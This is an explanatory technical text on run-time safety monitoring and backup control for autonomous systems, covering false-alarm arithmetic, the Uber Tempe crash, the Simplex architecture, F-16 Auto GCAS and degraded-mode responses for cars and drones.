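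Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The officer reviewing them is suspicious and catches 80, so 20 wrong targets get through. A new version proposes only 40 wrong targets, but after a few weeks of good results the officer relaxes and catches just 12 of them, so 28 get through. The officer and the program together now approve 40% more wrong targets, even though the program's error rate has fallen by more than half. Testing the program alone would not reveal this increase. The new version would help only if the officer still caught more than half of its mistakes.

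The officer and the program together can even make more mistakes than the program alone. If the officer also rejects 3% of the 960 correct proposals, that adds 29 mistakes to the 28 wrong approvals, for a total of 57, compared with 40 without review. But if approving a wrong target does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the review is still worthwhile because it cuts the total harm from 400 to 309, counting each wrong rejection as 1.

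The manual on AI-enabled systems therefore tells testers to evaluate the human-machine team as well as the model. They must measure how often the system acts in ways nobody intended, how well users can predict its actions, and whether users recognize unexpected behaviour and react to it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, calls for work on "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, to start earlier.

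DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. They are less useful for measuring trust, because an officer who overlooks a mistake doesn't know to report it. Testers can instead plant known errors among the system's proposals and count how many the officer catches, preferably after several weeks of use, when habits have formed.

The US Air Force has run a series of exercises in which AI helps officers make decisions. Officials praised the results, but the algorithms proposed some bad or nonsensical options, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Nonsensical options are probably less dangerous than a plausible plan based on a wrong location, which an officer would find much harder to spot. The manual's procedures don't yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so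 testers of those systems have to work out their own.

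## How does a system notice that it is misbehaving?

Testing before release misses some failures, so designers add run-time monitors to catch them during use. Simple monitors are easy to trust but check very little. Monitors that learn from data can check much more, but they raise many more false alarms.

### Timers, limits and formal rules

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that runs down towards zero. The main program has to reset it on every cycle, perhaps ten times a second. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and triggers an alarm or a restart. The timer does not detect faults that leave the program running, such as a drone repeatedly calculating the wrong position.

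Limit checks compare measurements with fixed bounds. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a monitor can check the range and frequency of a component's inputs, its outputs and some of its internal state. The pharmacy's drone might have limits on its position (the edge of the mapped area), its speed and its time in the air. These limits would stop a drone that strayed across the boundary, but not one that landed on somebody inside it. Tighter limits catch more faults, but also interrupt the drone when it has good reason to do something unusual, such as swerving around a crane.

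Some rules depend on timing as well as size, and engineers often write these in signal temporal logic. Suppose the drone has 20 seconds to climb after losing its radio link, and must then stay at 55 metres or higher until a minute has passed:

G[20, 60] (h ≥ 55)

Here h is the height in metres, and G means "always" during the period in brackets. A monitor can calculate whether the drone meets the rule and also by how much, which is called the robustness value:

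ρ = minimum of (h(t) − 55), for t from 20 to 60 seconds

If the drone's lowest height in that period is 58 metres, ρ is 3. If a sensor sticks and the drone flies home at 20 metres, a monitor with its own height sensor calculates ρ as −35. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) explains that a positive value means the rule holds and a negative value means it has been broken. A fall from 3 towards zero gives some warning before the drone breaks the rule.

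If the rule uses F ("eventually") instead of G, the robustness value is a maximum instead of a minimum, because the drone needs to reach 55 metres only once. The monitor then can't detect a violation until the whole period has passed. Software such as *RTAMT* (2025) calculates these values while a robot is running, and *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends them to a language that can express more complicated rules. These methods don't help if the rule is wrong. The drone that crossed the path of a landing helicopter at sixty metres would have had a robustness value of 5, which means that it obeyed the rule.

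### Comparing two channels

Another approach is to have two sensors or computers do the same job and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. This can catch an error without anyone specifying the right answer in advance. Adding a third makes it possible to identify the faulty one by majority vote. The method misses any error that affects all of them in the same way.

Choosing between channels can also go wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. The selected computer gave correct commands, but a fault in it stopped them from reaching the pumps. A third device measured the fuel separately and could warn of a low level, but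 the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both main computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

A monitor can also check a robot's plans against its earlier ones. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), raises an alarm if the movements a robot plans at one moment don't fit those it planned just before. This check can miss a stalled robot that plans the same useless movement every time, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that two detectors together found 18% more failures than either did alone.

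### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Learned models are often unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. An out-of-distribution detector tries to recognize such inputs. In one common method, the model computes a list of numbers from each training image, and the detector records the average and spread of these lists. It then measures how far a new image's list is from the average and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set limit.

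An input can be unfamiliar to a system and still be inside its operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside its domain. The car may still fail to recognize a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, because the training images included so few examples. A limit check on the car's location would catch the first problem but not the second.

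An unfamiliar situation also doesn't always lead to failure. A robot may successfully pick up a cup from a tablecloth it has never encountered. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) make the same point about today's general-purpose robot models in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. Their method measures how much several versions of the robot's control model disagree about the next movement, rather than how unfamiliar the situation is. Its overall accuracy at detecting failures was eight percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

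Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. Guessing scores 0.5. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a standard distance-based detector scored 0.78 on a real robot doing kitchen tasks the robot had been trained on, and 0.63 on new ones. The drop matters because a detector of unfamiliar inputs should be most useful on new tasks.

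Even these modest scores may be flattering. In many experiments, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. An alarm that simply goes off late in the run will therefore catch most failures. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared a clock with no sensors against FIPER, a published detector that combines unfamiliar camera images with uncertainty about the next action. On one block-pushing task the results were:

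| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 98% | 56% | 0.71 |
| Clock | 100% | 6% | 0.97 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks, but it did so by raising alarms late. It was never significantly better than FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established that such detectors give useful early warning.

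Some monitors also learn from failed runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) separates a control model's internal activity into features that people can name. If the feature for "gripper about to close" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot is probably closing its gripper too early. A monitor using these features reached 0.991 with one control model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every failure scores higher than every success. A version that used the model's raw internal activity reached 0.988 but raised twice as many false alarms.

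Such a score doesn't show how early the alarm comes, which is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly when a failure begins. Ahmed and colleagues date a failure from when the robot drops something or from the time by which most successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reaches, whichever comes first. The robot may have made its mistake well before then. Their monitor also needs to learn from recorded failures, which can be dangerous and expensive to collect on a real machine.

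### Why most alarms are false

A false alarm rate that looks low in a laboratory can be far too high in service, because real danger is so rare. Suppose a car meets a dangerous situation once in 100,000 hours. Its monitor detects 99% of them and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Over 100,000 hours:

- real alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms = 100,000/1,000 = 100
- share of alarms that are real = 0.99/(0.99 + 100) = 0.98%

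About one alarm in 100 is real. Perfect detection would barely change this, but cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 hours would make half of the alarms real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same arithmetic to conclude that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies this arithmetic to cars, where few warnings will precede a real collision even with very good sensors.

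Whether one in 100 is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would have 20 false alarms a day and one real danger every five days. If each alarm makes a taxi slow down gently, that many false alarms may be acceptable. If it makes the taxi brake as hard as possible on a busy road, the false alarms could cause more crashes than the monitor prevents. If the alarms go to a person, that person will probably stop taking them seriously. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019) warns that people who get too many false alarms learn to ignore the real ones.

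*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes reporting both the hazard that remains with a monitor in place and the monitor's availability cost, meaning how much useful operation it takes away. For example, an aircraft that lands by camera might abandon its landing every time the monitor raises an alarm. An airline might accept this if the aircraft can try again, but would be unlikely to if it is short of fuel.

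### Reducing false alarms, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is a persistence check, which raises an alarm only if the problem lasts. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor, for example, raises one only after several suspicious frames in a row. If nine in ten of the taxi's false alarms last less than half a second, waiting that long leaves ten false alarms per 100,000 hours, and about one alarm in 11 is then real. At 30 miles per hour, the taxi travels almost seven metres during the wait. A longer wait would remove few of the remaining false alarms if they have a lasting cause, such as low sun.

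A monitor can also add up weak evidence over many readings. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) does this for driving software that predicts where other road users will go, by tracking how wrong the predictions turn out to be. Stricter control of false alarms again means slower detection. In the standard theory, when false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay is roughly

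delay ≈ ln(T)/D

where both the delay and T, the average time between false alarms, are counted in readings, and D measures how much the readings change when something goes wrong. If they follow a normal curve and shift by one standard deviation, D is 0.5. Making false alarms ten times rarer then costs ln(10)/0.5, or 4.6 more readings, which is about half a second at ten readings a second. If the shift is half as large, it costs almost two seconds. Subtle faults are therefore much more expensive to wait for than obvious ones.

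Two monitors that must agree can do better still if they are independent. Two monitors like the one in the taxi, each with false alarms that last a second, would raise a false alarm together by coincidence about once in 1.8 billion hours and would still detect 98% of dangers. But if just one false alarm in 100 has a cause that affects both monitors, false alarms come once in 100,000 hours and only half of the alarms are real. Nearly all the remaining false alarms come from shared causes, so a camera and a radar, which are less likely to share them, make a better pair than two cameras.

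Requiring agreement also means waiting for the slower monitor. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced FIPER, compared requiring both of FIPER's signals with accepting either one. Requiring both produced far fewer false alarms and still predicted 91% of failures, but accepting either was faster and caught more failures. The paper suggests accepting either signal when a failure could endanger people, which makes sense if the response to a false alarm is harmless.

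### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat. The table is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

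| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Detected an emergency and held off braking |
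| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, though the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. It was in effect a persistence check, and it used up one of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. Even afterwards, the software was designed to brake hard only if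 that would avoid the crash altogether, so it did not brake hard to reduce the speed at which it hit her.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because its radar might have interfered with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo's system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Most of the difference in outcome therefore came from what each system did after detecting the emergency.

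The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. It accepted that a short delay could be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but found that the design had removed layers of protection. Uber later eliminated the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it had also improved the tracking software and was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour instead of 45, so the result doesn't prove that the delay had been unnecessary.

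### Can a monitor make an untrusted system safe?

Designers often hope to put a simple monitor around a complicated system and then trust the pair, even if nobody can verify the complicated part. Littlewood and Rushby give this idea a mathematical basis. They show that the rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F × P

where F is how often the main system fails, P is the probability that the monitor contains any flaw that could make it miss a failure, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share.

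F can be multiplied by P because P is the probability that the monitor has any flaw at all, and whether it has one doesn't affect how often the main system fails. The bound avoids the mistake of assuming that the two programs fail independently, because it assumes that a flawed monitor misses every failure. If the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, undetected failures happen at most once in 10 million hours, as long as M is zero.

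To justify such a small P, engineers need a monitor simple enough to prove correct. A timer, a limit check or a short formal rule could plausibly meet that standard. If a learned detector is already known to miss some failures, its P is one, and the formula gives the same result as it would with no monitor. Such a detector can still be useful, but engineers have to show that by testing it.

**Shared sensors.** Suppose one failure in 100 comes from a sensor that the system and its monitor both use. M is then one per million hours, and the bound on undetected failures becomes 11 times higher. Improving the monitor's software can't bring that bound below M, so the drone's monitor needs its own height sensor. Littlewood and Rushby also cite a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. They attribute it to a poor method of filtering false spikes out of sensor data, in software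 that had no independent backup.

A monitor can have no flaws of its own and still enforce a bad rule. In 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. Its monitoring system treated any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data, so it raised an alarm and triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had worked as specified. They recommend taking a monitor's rules from the safety case, which concerns the safety of the whole system, instead of from the software's detailed requirements, which may contain the mistake the monitor is supposed to catch.

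The formula counts a failure as detected even if the alarm comes an instant before impact, but in practice the alarm has to come while a backup controller can still prevent the harm. If the drone must stay five metres from people and needs eight metres to stop, the monitor has to raise the alarm at 13 metres, plus however far the drone flies during any persistence check. At that distance, many more people who were never in danger will set it off.

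## How does control pass to a simpler backup?

The Simplex architecture, the best-known design for handing over control after an alarm, keeps a backup controller ready and switches to it early enough to avoid harm.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex because factories and armed forces were keeping outdated software rather than risk a bad upgrade, which could stop a whole plant. The usual protection against failures was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) pointed out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that voting makes upgrades either useless or dangerous. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one, while if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug,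 the system uses the faulty output.

Simplex gives the programs different jobs instead:

- The advanced controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network, or any other software that nobody can fully verify.
- The backup controller may perform worse, but it is simple enough to verify and can keep the system safe.
- The decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the backup if the command could lead somewhere the backup can't recover from.

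Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a verified program checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list again. The fast program can only rearrange the items, not change or delete them, so the final list is always correct.

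Sorting is an easy case because a program can check the answer before anyone uses it. Often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct, so Simplex checks only whether the backup could still recover after the command, and allows the command if it could. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex new flight controller and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's, a design with over 25 years of use. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can stabilize.

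### The recoverable set and the switching rule

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set that the system never leaves if the backup takes control inside it. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

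Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour) towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup simply brakes. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 6 m/s²:

- distance during the delay = 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m
- braking distance = 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m
- total = 26.25 m

At any speed v, the car is in the recoverable set if the gap to the obstacle is at least 0.5v + v²/12. If the backup takes over when the gap is 20 metres, the car still hits the obstacle at 8.7 metres per second.

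Switching at exactly 26.25 metres would be slightly too late, because the decision module checks the gap only at intervals. Say it checks ten times a second, and the advanced controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 metres per second, at which speed it needs 27.2 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act at about 28.7 metres. In general, the decision module follows three steps:

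1. Predict the state at the next check if the proposed command goes ahead.
2. If that state is in the recoverable set, allow the command.
3. Otherwise, use the backup.

The proof of safety starts with the car in the recoverable set. Every allowed command and the backup keep it there, so it never leaves, however bad the advanced controller is. As Hobbs and colleagues note, engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the advanced controller, because the proof doesn't depend on how that controller works.

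A single formula describes the recoverable set for a car and a wall, but for an aircraft among mountains the set is usually too complicated to calculate in advance. The decision module can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe. These simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run.

Designers also need a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. If it regains control as soon as the car is recoverable, it may repeat the command that caused the problem, and the car will alternate between braking and accelerating. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be stable as well as safe before the switch back. A stricter design might keep the backup in control until the car has stopped or a person has checked it.

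### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system uses the same design, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. Fighter pilots can pass out in hard turns or lose track of which way is up. The Air Force estimated that controlled flight into the ground caused 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*.

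*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 presentation by Skoog, the project's manager at NASA, describes how the system predicts a crash. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from existing sensors and looks up the ground ahead in a stored terrain map. It reduces this terrain to a side view, keeping only the highest point at each distance. Then it simulates a recovery starting now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb. If the simulated path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the autopilot takes over and flies the recovery.

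The system starts a recovery only when it can hardly be delayed any longer. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system doesn't try to predict what the pilot will do. To find out when alert pilots act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.

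Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the collision-avoidance system's last priority because, if the navigation sensors fail, an automatic recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs and does nothing if a part it depends on has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

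Each of these exceptions means the system won't prevent some crashes. The ranking still makes sense, because the system can't prevent any crashes if pilots turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the ranking was critical to the system's acceptance, and that one pilot expected pilots to turn the system off after a single false recovery.

The Air Force developed the technology over 22 years on an experimental F-16, logging more than 2,500 automatic recoveries and using more than 40 evaluation pilots. Skoog credits it with preventing the loss of that aircraft in 1995. For the later tests, engineers planned to simulate every run first and begin with at least four seconds of reaction time to spare. They would then cut this to three, two and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. That phase ended with its 103rd flight, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's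 *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine put the total at 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

The clearest case of Auto GCAS saving a pilot in service came in May 2016, when a student over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the student's F-16 level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

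The case is convincing because an unconscious pilot could not have saved the aircraft, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes of equipped aircraft, including those in which the system was off or inactive. Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98%, which is impressive for a last resort but far below the standard for airliners. The Air Force's testers are still working on fixes, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

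Many of the known losses involve aircraft without the system. By 2009, Skoog had counted seven accidents and five deaths since the project began that the system could have prevented. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to deliver the system faster, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The US Navy also plans to fit the system to two types of carrier jet, the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

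### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

Auto GCAS takes full control for a few seconds and then gives it back. A gentler method uses a control barrier function to change each command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

Take a delivery cart that obeys speed commands instantly and must stay at least two metres from a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall minus two metres, so the cart is safe as long as h is not negative. The barrier condition is

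dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the cart approaches at speed v, h shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α at 0.5 per second, the cart can approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 12 metres from the wall, but only 1 metre per second when it is four metres away. The filter passes slower commands unchanged and reduces faster ones to the limit. Under this rule, h never falls below its starting value times exp(−αt), which is always positive, so the cart never crosses the two-metre line.

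A car can't change speed instantly, so its h has to account for the braking distance. If we ignore the half-second delay, h is the gap minus v²/12, and the barrier condition limits the car's acceleration to 6αh/v − 6. The table compares the braking that each method would impose on a car still driving at 15 metres per second, with α again at 0.5.

| Gap to obstacle | Full switching | Barrier filter |
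|---|---|---|
| 50 m | None | None |
| 40 m | None | 1.75 m/s² |
| 30 m | None | 3.75 m/s² |
| 20 m | None | 5.75 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

The filter is smoother than switching, but it requires braking from 48.75 metres, which would interfere with a good controller that brakes late. A larger α would let the car get closer before braking harder. The filter also needs a suitable formula for h, which can be very hard to find for a complicated machine. With several controls, it has to solve a small optimization problem at every step. Switching needs only a backup and a way to check whether it would still work, so it is usually easier to verify.

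Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a compromise on the X-62, a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and mixes its commands with the pilot's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. λ rises towards one as the simulated manoeuvre comes closer to breaking a limit.

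In September 2024, pilots tested Guardrails by trying to break its limits on altitude, g-force and airspace. Guardrails completed all 14 test points, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the designers had used a simplified model of the aircraft's controls. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. Full switching avoids this tradeoff because it takes all control from the pilot. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails didn't prevent this because speed wasn't one of its limits.

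### Shields and other protection for learned controllers

A shield applies these methods to a policy learned by trial and reward. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would leave the safe set. It has to look beyond the next moment. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, for example, so the shield must keep it out of a valley too narrow to turn round in, even if it could enter safely.

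Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the drone can learn without crashing. The main alternative is to subtract points for unsafe actions, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee safety in operation. However, a policy that always trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid danger on its own. Researchers still don't know how best to include shields in training.

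If a neural network and its backup run on the same computer, a crash caused by the network also stops the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run in every control cycle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) addresses this problem with a hypervisor, which divides the computer into isolated parts so that a fault in one is less likely to disturb another.

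Other recent work aims to make the switch less cautious. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) considers systems with several backups. If the next lane is empty, the car could swerve instead of braking. Moving two metres sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second, in which the car travels 15 metres. The half-second delay adds 7.5 metres, so swerving needs 22.5 metres, compared with 26.25 for braking.

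The backup doesn't always have to be verified in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unverified program, even a neural network, proposes escape routes. A verified monitor checks each one, and the system always keeps the last route that passed. If the program fails to find a new route, the system follows the stored one. Designers then have to verify the monitor and its model of the world instead of the backup.

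Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM's F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally. It sets out an architecture for using functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, with run-time assurance as an alternative to proving them safe at the design stage. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from the Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the revision.

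F3269 allows several recovery functions, which can conflict. For example, an aircraft might be about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft might climb to safety even if that means crossing the boundary. A manufacturer that follows the standard has a recognized structure for its evidence, but still has to show that its own monitor and backup work.

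This matters more as learned controllers are developed for full-size aircraft. In July 2026, the US Air Force was testing F-16s modified so that AI agents can fly them (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). Guardrails can in principle supervise an AI pilot, but a human pilot flew in all 14 of its tests.

### What the proof assumes

The safety proof for the car depends on correct sensing, a correct physics model, and a backup that works from wherever the car is. If any of these fails, the car can crash even when the decision module follows its rule.

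If the sensors overestimate the gap by five metres, the switch that should act at 28.7 metres acts at 23.7, and the car hits the obstacle at 5.5 metres per second. A larger margin can cover errors of a known size, but not an obstacle that the sensors miss.

If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 45 metres to stop. If it switches at 28.7 metres, it crashes at almost 10 metres per second. Damage can have the same effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may not work once a physical failure has changed how the system moves. Designers could assume a wet road at all times, but then the car would keep a needlessly long gap in dry weather.

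In traffic, the first assumption to fail is probably that the backup can recover from the car's current state, because another driver can make it false. The proof holds only if nothing but the car's own commands can take it out of the recoverable set. That is nearly true for Auto GCAS, since terrain doesn't move. But if another driver, matching the car's speed of 15 metres per second, cuts in five metres ahead and brakes at 6 m/s², the car can't avoid a collision by braking. It can brake just as hard, but only after a half-second delay, so it needed a gap of 7.5 metres. It hits the other vehicle at a relative speed of 3 metres per second, although its sensors, brakes and software all worked as designed.

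Keeping a longer gap helps, but it also encourages more drivers to cut in. Designers have to assume limits on how other people drive. If the backup had to cope with anything another driver could do, the car could never pass oncoming traffic, because any of those drivers might swerve into its lane. The proof covers only traffic that stays within the assumed limits. It also assumes that a stopped car is safe, which is wrong on a railway crossing.

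## What should the system do when stopping is not safe?

Stopping protects people only if the system can safely stay where it stops. A warehouse robot can usually cut its motors and wait for someone to come. An airliner can't, so its designers add spare computers, sensors and power supplies to keep it flying until it reaches a runway. Engineers call the robot fail-safe and the airliner fail-operational.

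Whether a car can safely stop in its lane depends on the road. Suppose a car stops just past a bend that hides it until the driver behind is 80 metres away. That driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 miles per hour, the driver needs 35 metres to stop and easily avoids the car. At 67 miles per hour, the driver needs about 120 metres and hits the car at almost 50 miles per hour.

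The stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it can't finish its trip is officially called the mitigated risk condition (until recently, the "minimal risk condition"). FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, defines it as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't specify how large the reduction must be, so a car stopped in a parking space and a car stopped in the fast lane could both meet it. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) notes a similar gap in J3016, the standard from the engineering body SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation.

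### A drone that loses its link

The pharmacy's drone can land in far more places than an airliner. Its rule for a lost radio link, to climb and fly straight back to the depot, doesn't cover a depot that is out of reach. A fuller routine might be:

1. Hover for a short time in case the link returns.
2. Climb to a set height and fly back to the depot.
3. If the depot is out of reach, fly to a landing site that somebody has already checked.
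4. If no such site is in reach, descend slowly onto the clearest ground the camera can find.

The battery limits how long the drone can wait. If it is 6 kilometres from the depot and flies at 15 metres per second, the trip home takes 400 seconds. With nine minutes of power and one minute kept in reserve, it can hover for 80 seconds before leaving. A headwind of 5 metres per second would lengthen the trip to 600 seconds, which is longer than the battery would last, so the drone would have to divert to another site at once. It therefore needs to recalculate which sites it can reach throughout the flight. It also needs to know its position, but a thief who jams the radio link may well jam satellite positioning too.

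### Choosing a response on the road

A car has more options than a drone, and designers can rank them by how much of the car still has to work.

| Response | What must still work | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits, such as a lower speed | Almost everything | A second fault leaves nothing in reserve |
| Finish the manoeuvre, such as clearing a junction | Steering, brakes, power and sensors for a few more seconds | The software has a wrong picture of what is nearby |
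| Leave the lane and park | The same, for longer, and a view of the path to the roadside | The car hits someone on the way |
| Stop within the lane | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane | Another vehicle runs into it |
| Brake in a straight line | Brakes | The car leaves its lane on a bend |

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the last two, which are the simplest and the most likely to leave a car in the way of traffic.

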